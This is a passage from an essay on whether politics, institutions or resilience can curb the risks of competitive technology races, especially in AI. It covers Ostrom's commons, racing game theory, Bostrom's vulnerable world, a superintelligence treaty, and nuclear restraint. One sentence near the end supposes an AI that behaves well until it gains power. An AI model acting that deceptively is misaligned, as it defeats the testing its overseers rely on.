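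Constructivists can point to cases in which politics redirected an industry. Acemoglu and Johnson's preferred example is renewable energy. Environmental movements changed what voters wanted, governments paid for research and guaranteed buyers for clean electricity, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. This happened among competing countries. Feenberg himself is less optimistic, and writes that the fossil fuel industry still dominates the energy system despite the evidence of climate change.

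Solar power also became cheap enough that countries gained by adopting it. Its success therefore shows that politics can make a better technology available, which competition may then favor, but not that politics can block a dangerous technology that still offers an advantage.

### When only a few firms can build

A Victorian mechanic with a new idea for a bicycle could build one in a workshop. Users of the most capable AI models can complain about them or find new uses for them, but they cannot build a rival, because very few organizations can afford the computing power. Neff reported in 2025 that two American companies controlled 55 percent of the world's cloud computing capacity.

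Constructivists can fairly reply that the Minitel's users did not own the telephone network, and AIDS patients did not own the laboratories. A group can influence a design if the builders need something from that group. AIDS researchers, for example, could not run trials without patients. AI companies need customers, skilled staff, electricity and land, and each of these needs gives someone a chance to bargain.

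Redesigning technology democratically also requires governments. In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that public authorities spent years funding AI, writing strategies for it and encouraging its adoption, so it did not simply outpace slow legislators. If public money helped set AI's direction, the public can ask for a different one. But a government that helped build an industry may be reluctant to restrain it. Doezema and Frahm also report that at least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies.

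As a more general reason for doubt, Winner cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that ordinary Americans' preferences had almost no independent influence on policy. Other political scientists have since pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agree about most proposed policies, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. This is less reassuring on issues where the two groups disagree, which may include who should own and control AI.

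Local politics shows more concretely what citizens can do. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan for a huge data center after residents objected that it would use too much water in a desert. The developer went ahead on the same site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water.

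## The view that institutions can change the incentives

Some political scientists accept that competition in technology drives people to build dangerous things, but they see that competition as a product of rules about who may do what and who pays for the damage. They think institutions can change this underlying driver of technological risk if their rules cover everyone who is competing. In Tucson, for example, the city council had no authority over the data center's new site, but a state government probably could have stopped the project.

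### How villages restrain themselves

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the loss of grass, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. This is the two-lab game with more players. Hardin saw only two solutions, state control and private property.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people manage shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, work for which she shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics. She found that users often make and enforce their own rules, sometimes for generations. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares grasslands in Russia, China and Mongolia. Russia and China had moved herders into state-owned collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided the land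 among households. Mongolia let groups of herders keep moving between seasonal pastures. About three quarters of the Russian grassland was in poor condition, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian. The three countries differ in other ways too, but the grassland was in worse condition under Hardin's two remedies, state control and division among households, than under the group management he had left out.

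Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker also tested the idea in a laboratory. Eight players could each put tokens into a shared resource, which paid less per token as the total rose. The group would earn most with a total of 36 tokens, while game theory predicts that selfish players will put in 64. Players who could not talk did even worse than predicted. When they could talk face to face, they often agreed on a limit and mostly kept to it, although nobody could enforce their promises. Groups that also agreed on a system of fines earned 90 percent of the maximum after paying the fines.

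The real groups that lasted shared several features. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most users could help to change them. The people who checked for cheating were users or answered to the users. Penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders. Users had a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government recognized their right to organize. Where a resource was part of a larger system, such as a canal network, the groups were organized in several layers.

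*From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats these principles as a way to change selection pressures, which makes them a possible answer to Dafoe. In a group without rules, the members who take the most do best, and others copy them. Good rules make cooperation more rewarding. But Dafoe was writing about competition between societies, and a village's fishing rules do not protect it from a stronger neighbor. Societies would need rules among themselves to change the pressures of that competition.

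### What changes between rival states

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, thinks most of Ostrom's principles also work for global resources, such as the climate, and for the risks of new technologies, but are much harder to carry out there. For example, the companies that do the most damage are in the best position to measure it but have an incentive to underreport it, so monitors have to be independent of those companies.

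AI is easier to govern than the climate in one respect. Billions of people burn fuel, but only a few companies, mostly in two countries, can build the most capable models. Their directors would fit around one table. Most of the other conditions are less favorable:

| What helps a village | Whether it holds between states racing to build AI |
|---|---|
| There are few users, and they can talk to each other | Yes, for the most capable models |
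| Users suffer if they ruin the resource | Yes, if the danger is extinction, but a state may expect rivals to bear lesser harms |
| Users can see who is cheating | Partly, since a data center is hard to hide but software research is not |
| Penalties start low and rise | Not if the first serious violation wins the race |
| A higher authority backs the users' rules | No, since no government stands above the states |
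| Users can learn from their mistakes | Not if the first mistake is a catastrophe |

A treaty also binds only the states that agree to it, and Ostrom and colleagues point out that a reluctant government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. They add that people who ruined a pasture could once move elsewhere, but humanity has only one globe to experiment with.

### Fines, threats and the last round

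The two-lab game shows how strong a rule has to be to deter racing. Suppose we add an inspector who has probability *p* of catching a laboratory that races and who imposes a penalty *F* when it is caught. The expected penalty for racing is then *pF*.

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 − *pF* by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 − *pF* by racing. Either way, A does better by holding back when *pF* is more than 1. If the inspector catches half of all violations, *F* has to be more than 2; if only one in ten, *F* has to be more than 10, which is two and a half times the prize for winning.

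Weak enforcement may even be worse than none. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers decided how much time to spend gathering from an imaginary forest. In five villages, the experimenters announced a legal limit, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection in each round. These villagers took more from the forest than those in five other villages, who had no rule but could talk to each other.

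Laboratories might also restrain each other without an inspector if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to race forever after a single violation. A laboratory that cheats gains 1 point immediately, getting 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. Let δ be the value it places on a point in the next round relative to a point now. The later losses are then worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). This is at least 1 when δ is at least one third, so even a rather impatient laboratory has reason to keep its promise, provided each can see what the other is doing.

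Real people seem to prefer milder threats. Ostrom's team studied dozens of fisheries and irrigation systems and found no group that punished a single violation by abandoning restraint forever.

Threats about later rounds don't work if the first winner ends the game. Suppose A races alone and builds an AI that lets it block every rival. A gets 4 in every round from then on, while B gets 0 and cannot retaliate. Since racing gets A 4 a round instead of 3, it is better however much A cares about the future, and the more A cares, the greater the temptation.

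Fines fail for the same reason if the inspector discovers the violation after the race is over, because there may be nobody able to make the winner pay. In a race for a decisive prize, *p* must therefore be the chance of catching a cheat before the race ends.

### Bostrom's black ball

Some technologies might require much more control than inspecting a few laboratories. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

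Nuclear weapons turned out to be what Bostrom calls a gray ball, a technology that does harm without destroying civilization, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but some students would have guessed why, and people would have hidden some of the materials. Even in his optimistic version, people with bombs destroy many cities before the police gain control.

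His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

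- States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes almost impossible.
- States have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

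| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people will bring it about | Biology kits that let anyone with basic training kill millions |
| Type-2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to do enormous damage | A weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first |
| Type-2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little damage, and the total is devastating | A profitable process that causes disastrous pollution |
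| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by accident | An experiment that starts an unstoppable reaction |

A race between states to build AI is closest to Type-2a, and the remedy for that is stronger global governance. An AI that anyone could copy and use to make weapons would be a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom thinks a general defense against that type would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. He imagines people wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behavior and alerts the police. In some cases, the surveillance system would have to exist before the dangerous invention.

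He does not propose building this now, and he describes more limited measures that would protect against some black balls. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.

The full remedy could do terrible harm. A government that can monitor every bomb maker can use the same system to track every dissident, and its successors will inherit that system. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might well count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's own terms. Surveillance would then replace one existential risk with another, and nobody knows which is larger.

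### Jonas and the case for fear

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), another of Heidegger's former students, argued that people should restrain technology before they have proof of disaster. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) examines the political side of Jonas's main book on the subject, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979).

Jonas started from the premise that people can now do things whose consequences they cannot foresee, and that some of those consequences could end human life. He thought nobody had the right to make humanity's existence or essence "a stake in the hazards of action". He therefore argued that when forecasts disagree and the stakes are that high, people should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. He also thought people had a duty to imagine distant disasters vividly enough to fear them, because they discover what they value when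 they see it under threat. He called this the "heuristics of fear". *Technology, philosophy and faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, reads this heuristic as a corrective to the belief that people must improve the human lot at all costs.

Jonas's rule is most persuasive when doing without a technology is safe. It gives less guidance when developing the technology and doing without it could both end in disaster. Einstein also acted on a prophecy of doom when he wrote to Roosevelt, and his letter helped to start the atomic bomb program. An American official who fears a Chinese superintelligence could cite Jonas in favor of racing to build one first.

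Jonas doubted that democracies could impose the sacrifices he had in mind. Unborn people have no vote, and living voters can remove a politician who asks them to consume less. He thought a well-meaning tyranny might be better at imposing such sacrifices, and that its rulers might even have to deceive the public for its own good, as in Plato's "noble lie".

Many readers have found this alarming. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* (2021) concludes that Jonas's politics are incompatible with liberal democracy. The philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, finds the noble lie self-contradictory because it coerces people into a responsibility that they should take on freely. Dinneen answers that Jonas meant his remarks on tyranny to frighten people, so that they would change willingly while they still can.

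That may be what Jonas intended, but it does not show that a tyranny would succeed. Russia's collectives did the most harm to the grasslands, and rulers who lie to the public make it harder for anyone to report that a policy is failing. Jonas's own rule also counts against tyranny, because it protects the essence of humanity as well as its existence. He was more hopeful about avoiding nuclear war, which he thought plain fear could mostly prevent because the decision-makers would die too. The same could be true of AI if leaders believed that it might kill them.

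### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an "off switch" for AI, has worked out in detail what states would have to agree on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards AI that is much better than humans at every mental task, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

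The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is strict. By the proposal's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow. People could keep using models that already existed.

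Inspectors would check compliance mainly by watching chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and few companies can make them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

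Watching chips would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. The coalition could lower the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning some AI research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and suggest that governments interview them and protect whistleblowers.

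This is the proposal's most intrusive part and probably its weakest. A new training method can fit in a short document, and a government could hide a small research group much more easily than a data center.

The proposal acknowledges that a government could abuse these powers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is far away, people would have to put up with the monitoring for years with less benefit.

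Such a treaty would make one kind of competition between the United States and China unprofitable, though they could still compete in trade, weapons and much else. Ostrom's fishers do the same when they limit their catch while still wanting fish. The rivalry may produce some other danger, as a sceptic can say, but for as long as the treaty held, it would act on the driver of AI risk as well as on the products.

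### Who punishes the strongest?

A sceptic will ask who would enforce the rules on the United States or China, whichever was ahead, since neither can call the police as villagers can.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to monitor each other. The two countries would govern the treaty through a joint council and keep gathering their own intelligence, so neither would have to trust a neutral agency. States that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. The coalition would have to include both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. Somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only those two countries stopped.

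These penalties would work much better against a small country than against either leader. Sabotaging a data center in a state with nuclear weapons could start a war, so the threat is not very believable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, relies more on controlling supplies. Chips would report their use directly to an international agency, members would get technical help, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to the best hardware. Even the strongest competitor needs parts from abroad, because the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from a single Dutch company. But a country that already had enough chips could break the agreement and finish its project before the shortage affected it. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place shortens the time others would have to respond. If states dismantled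 the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild.

If Abiri is right that a lead will not last, as in the second version of the two-lab game, then it is worth less than it looks, and a treaty would hardly need penalties. It would still need inspectors who could show each side that the other was holding back.

Without a world government to force them, states have limited their weapons and, in the Montreal Protocol, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They are more likely to do the same with superintelligence if they see it as a danger to themselves than if they see it as a prize. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop, and the AI agreements that governments and companies have signed since then fall far short of stopping.

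## The view that governance need not reach the drivers

Even if states never agree to stop racing, people may be able to live safely with what the race produces. Public health works this way. Smallpox is the only human disease anyone has eradicated. The bacterium that causes cholera still lives in rivers and coastal waters, and no government expects to get rid of it, but people with clean water and working sewers hardly ever catch the disease.

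Some writers on technology reject the sceptics' usual assumption that safety requires removing the source of the danger. They would leave the underlying driver alone and use governance to limit harms, control uses and sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive. Their plan is less ambitious than a treaty against superintelligence, but it works only if people notice each danger in time to act.

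### Choosing what can be undone

A technology is hard to judge while it is new and hard to change later. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and it helps explain why people so often notice problems too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, also proposed a way out, but Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite the dilemma and rarely engage with the rest of his argument.

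*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains the argument with Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but they could not have predicted smog or the effects of leaded gasoline. Now everyone knows about the harms, but so much else depends on cars that changing cars means changing many other things too.

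Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, since he did not think better forecasts would help. A decision is easy to correct if its mistakes show up quickly, cost little in the meantime and are cheap to undo. He therefore preferred small units that people could build quickly, without much capital or special infrastructure, and wanted to keep several alternatives open. He thought nuclear power stations, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle all failed this test.

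Suppose a planner expects a region to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity in ten years. A single large power station would cost $4 billion and take ten years to build. Ten small stations would cost $500 million each and take two years each, so the planner could build them two at a time and stop if demand was lower than expected.

| New demand after ten years | Cost of one large station | Cost of small stations |
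|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts, as forecast | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 400 megawatts | $4 billion | $2 billion |

The small stations cost $1 billion more if the forecast is right and save $2 billion if it is wrong. Collingridge would choose them. He also warned that a planner who chose the large station might never discover the mistake, because of what he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners tend to build generously in case demand grows, and consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast seems to have been correct.

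Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that Collingridge cannot say when it is worth paying for. If *p* is the chance of low demand, the small stations are cheaper on average when 2*p* is more than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is more than one third. A planner who knows nothing about future demand cannot tell whether *p* is that high. Croy thinks people usually know something, since the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908. He proposes a weaker but more usable rule than Collingridge's, under which developers would include some correctable options among those they pursue but would not have to make every technology correctable.

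Collingridge did pay some attention to the drivers. He thought competition made technologies harder to correct, because firms and states put their effort into improving the same design and stop looking for others. He also distrusted experts with a stake in a technology. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, who was the leading authority on lead in the 1930s and also medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive for gasoline. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted the affected groups to share power, each with a veto, but as Genus and Stirling complain, he never explained who counts as affected or how they would get a veto.

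### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar approach to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures, and that it will change society over decades. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

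They expect this slow pace because a new AI method does little until somebody turns it into a product and organizations learn to use it. Electric motors raised factories' productivity only about 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

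Narayanan and Kapoor think society should put most of its defenses where people use AI, not inside the models. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. Similarly, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence. They call the general aim "resilience", the capacity to take a shock and keep working. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and giving defenders access to good AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organization RAND, also wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy.

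Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. If the limits left everyone relying on a few approved models, a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would presumably reject the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

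Narayanan and Kapoor do think regulation can end some races. American steamboat and meatpacking companies neglected safety because the harm fell on other people, until regulators made the companies pay for it. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, partly because Cruise lost its license. These rules changed companies' incentives, so the position goes beyond coping with harms. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and the kind of competition Dafoe describes is strongest there.

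### What a few months are worth

Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about software. For years anyone has been able to download programs that find security flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders gained more from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. However, in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect trouble again for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defenses.

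They estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. If so, restrictions can gain only a few months, which defenders should use to prepare. Nuclear nonproliferation worked better because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no ingredient as hard to do without. They also fear that governments would acquire lasting power over what people may publish. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, though encryption later made online banking possible.

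A few months may be enough time to repair a web browser but not to replace the equipment in every hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. That is a serious weakness in a plan whose main attraction is that it needs only ordinary politics. They reply that ordinary politics has to improve anyway, since AI will not be the last technology with dangerous uses.

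### Slow adoption and fast models

The evidence on adoption mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A survey they cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours. In May 2026 they cited the writer Derek Thompson, who had noted that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. AI now writes most software code, but Narayanan says in Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that the number of employed software engineers is still growing. People still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

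The models have improved much faster. About three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Yascha Mounk, the host of the Persuasion interview, said they already rivaled the very best human engineers at writing code. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

None of this refutes a theory about adoption. Mathematics is also a favorable case for AI, because a wrong proof injures nobody and computers can often check proofs. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to take over AI research gradually. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself so effectively that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor posit will no longer matter. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that well-informed people take this possibility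 seriously.

AI's economic effects have been about as gradual as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but the models' progress looks more like what their critics predicted. That progress matters more for safety, because an attacker needs only the model and does not have to wait for the wider economy to adopt it.

*AI is not normal technology* rejects the premise that AI is normal but argues that the policies based on it may still be right, because slowing down defensive AI would be especially dangerous if adversaries were quickly improving their weapons.

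### How solar power became cheap

Differential technological development goes further than resilience, because it changes what people invent and when. Drago, who used the idea to argue against Mechanize, thinks renewable energy is one of its best examples. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal.

The US space program was an early customer for solar cells, which it used to power satellites. Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels in 1994. Germany passed a law in 2000 that made grid companies buy solar electricity for 20 years at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the usual price. Electricity customers paid for this through their bills. Chinese local governments and state banks then helped manufacturers build enormous factories.

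Prices fell because manufacturers learned by making more solar panels. Each time the total number of panels ever made doubled, the price dropped by roughly 20 percent. After ten doublings, the price was about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) of what it had been. Subsidies mattered most at the start, when hardly anyone would have bought panels without them.

Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024. Drago says they now produce close to half, but that is nearer to their share of generating capacity. In some countries they helped replace fossil fuels. Britain got about 40 percent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024, though gas and a tax on carbon also contributed. But the world burned more fossil fuel in 2024 than in any earlier year, because demand for energy kept rising.

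Renewable energy thus changed the direction of development without reaching the underlying driver, the growing demand for energy. The world would have burned more coal without it. But carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so the planet keeps warming as long as people keep burning large amounts of fossil fuel.

Solar power is a substitute for coal, and a substitute helps only when the danger is a side effect. A power company doesn't want the smoke, so it will switch to a clean source if that source is cheap enough. Someone who wants to start a pandemic wants the danger itself, so a better vaccine won't persuade them to stop. The vaccine can only protect the victims, and only if they get it in time.

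Drago notes that the world had a long time between industrialization and catastrophic climate change to develop renewables, but there may be much less time with AI. Drago wants companies to build AI that helps workers before others build AI that replaces them, and thinks the best time is now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on it. If too many workers lose their jobs first, the market for AI that helps them could disappear.

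### When defenses come late

In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that late in 2026 the US government and eight technology companies urged organizations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The call followed advances in cryptography made with AI. Mowshowitz thought the situation was still unclear but advised readers to upgrade anyway.

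This is partly a success for resilience, since the US standards agency had published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. The defense was available, but many organizations had not adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give society time, but it also delays defenders. Hurrying can cause problems too. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz describes a rise in computer failures, some of them caused by having to install security fixes so fast. No later upgrade can protect a secret message that somebody copied while it still had the old encryption.

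Most people can survive the theft of a message. But resilience depends on learning from failures, so it helps much less against a disaster nobody recovers from. Even a 1 percent chance of such a disaster each year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. Bostrom's black ball would be such a disaster, and so might an AI that escaped human control. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in late 2026 that humanity was nearing a point after which people could lose control, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

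Narayanan and Kapoor reply that loss of control is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further observations ruled out an impact. But astronomers could study the asteroid without making an impact more likely, whereas researchers may have to build a very powerful AI to find out how it behaves, and building it could increase the risk.

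Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A company would not put a robot in charge of a factory if it had stolen paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. Such testing is a good safeguard against clumsy AI, but a weaker one against AI that behaves well until it has power, though they point out that developers can also examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to detect deception.

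Their best reply is that nonproliferation does not remove the danger either. If governments rely on keeping AI in a few hands and someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one, a society without other defenses will suffer more. This is a strong reason to invest in resilience whatever else governments do, but they can still restrict access, just as a laboratory that keeps smallpox virus can both vaccinate its staff and lock up the samples.

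Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend that governments encourage companies to release models for anyone to download, and that they be ready to change course if AI turns out differently than expected. They admit that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control. Open release also fails Collingridge's test, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Restricting models to a few companies may also be hard to reverse, since those companies could become too powerful to regulate. But a government that withholds a model can still decide to release it later.

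## Whether societies have given up powerful technologies

A government that withholds a dangerous AI model must keep withholding it, possibly for decades, while every rival decides whether to do the same. People have tried this with other technologies, and their record can be used to test theories about what drives technological risk. The relevant cases are those of restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that seems feasible and useful, so abandoning a machine that never worked does not count.

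### What each view predicts

Those who blame competition expect restraint only where a technology offers little advantage or a substitute works nearly as well. Barnett and colleagues, for example, think efforts to prevent a technology will fail if its advantage is quick and overwhelming. Those who trust institutions expect restraint wherever inspectors can catch cheats and someone can punish them, even if the advantage is large.

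The institutional and competition views can both explain many of the same cases of restraint, since few people will risk a penalty for a small advantage. But only the institutional view predicts restraint when the advantage is large and cheating is easy to see, and only the competition view predicts it when the advantage is small and cheating is easy to hide.

A ban on a chemical with a good substitute would not satisfy Ellul, because it would simply replace one technique with another. Heidegger is harder to satisfy, because officials who ban a weapon after weighing its harms and benefits are still calculating. He might have accepted a refusal by people who had come to see the thing as not theirs to order and use. But he also said in 1955 that no commission of statesmen could brake the course of history in the atomic age, and the later history of the bomb is at least a test of that claim.

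### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

Some cases of societies forgoing a technology are odd. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases involve weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy.

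Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. This record is less impressive if only programs that were actually launched count. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored nuclear weapons, 16 or 17 had launched a program, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. By Bleek's count, about two thirds of the countries that explored the idea never got a bomb, but roughly six in ten of those that launched a program did.

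People easily miss technologies that nobody built. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but few people know about the bigger bomb Teller proposed. A rejected proposal leaves at most a file in an archive, and some of those files are still secret. Maas adds that people who do find the file tend to assume the technology would never have worked, because otherwise governments would have raced to build it. Lost buildings are overlooked in a similar way. In *No True Scotland*, Maas repeats the historian Benjamin Breen's observation that the Kushan empire built wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, near modern Peshawar in the second century. Few people think of them when they picture the ancient world, because lightning burned them down.

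A made-up example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose inventors propose 20 dangerous technologies. They build ten, find that six others don't work, and give up four that would have worked. The true rate of restraint among workable technologies is four in 14, or 29 percent. A historian who knows about all ten that were built but only one of the four given up will get one in 11, or 9 percent. Someone who counts every unbuilt technology as a case of restraint will get ten in 20, or 50 percent.

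Maas worries mainly about overlooking cases of restraint, but anyone who goes looking for restraint can easily see it where there was none. Some apparent restraint is only secrecy. The historical record also makes restraint look more reliable than it was, because nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study by his defense secretary had named eight that might get them within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, while Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never have. Carl Robichaud recounts this history in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* and notes that some two dozen countries keep part of what they would need to build a bomb but have gone no further.

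Robichaud gives several reasons why most countries have not built nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that had no bombs of their own. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries agreed to sell sensitive equipment only if international inspectors could check how buyers used it. States that broke the rules risked sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Robichaud suspects a shared norm mattered even more, because most governments came to think the bomb had little value for them.

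Inspection was weaker than the institutional view seems to require. Under the basic agreement, each country declares which sites inspectors may visit, and in the 1990s it turned out that Romania, North Korea and Iraq had all hidden nuclear work. Robichaud thinks a careful, patient cheat would probably succeed. So more countries have held back from building nuclear weapons than inspectors could have stopped.

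Argentina and Brazil are the closest example of the two-lab game ending well. Both had nuclear programs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and each worried about the other. After civilians replaced their military rulers, the two governments opened their nuclear sites to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency that still operates. They had little reason to expect a war, though, which made it easier to forgo the bomb.

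South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. It decided in 1989 to dismantle all six. Nothing better replaced them, so the case is close to what Ellul would have wanted to see. But the bombs had lost much of their purpose as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola.

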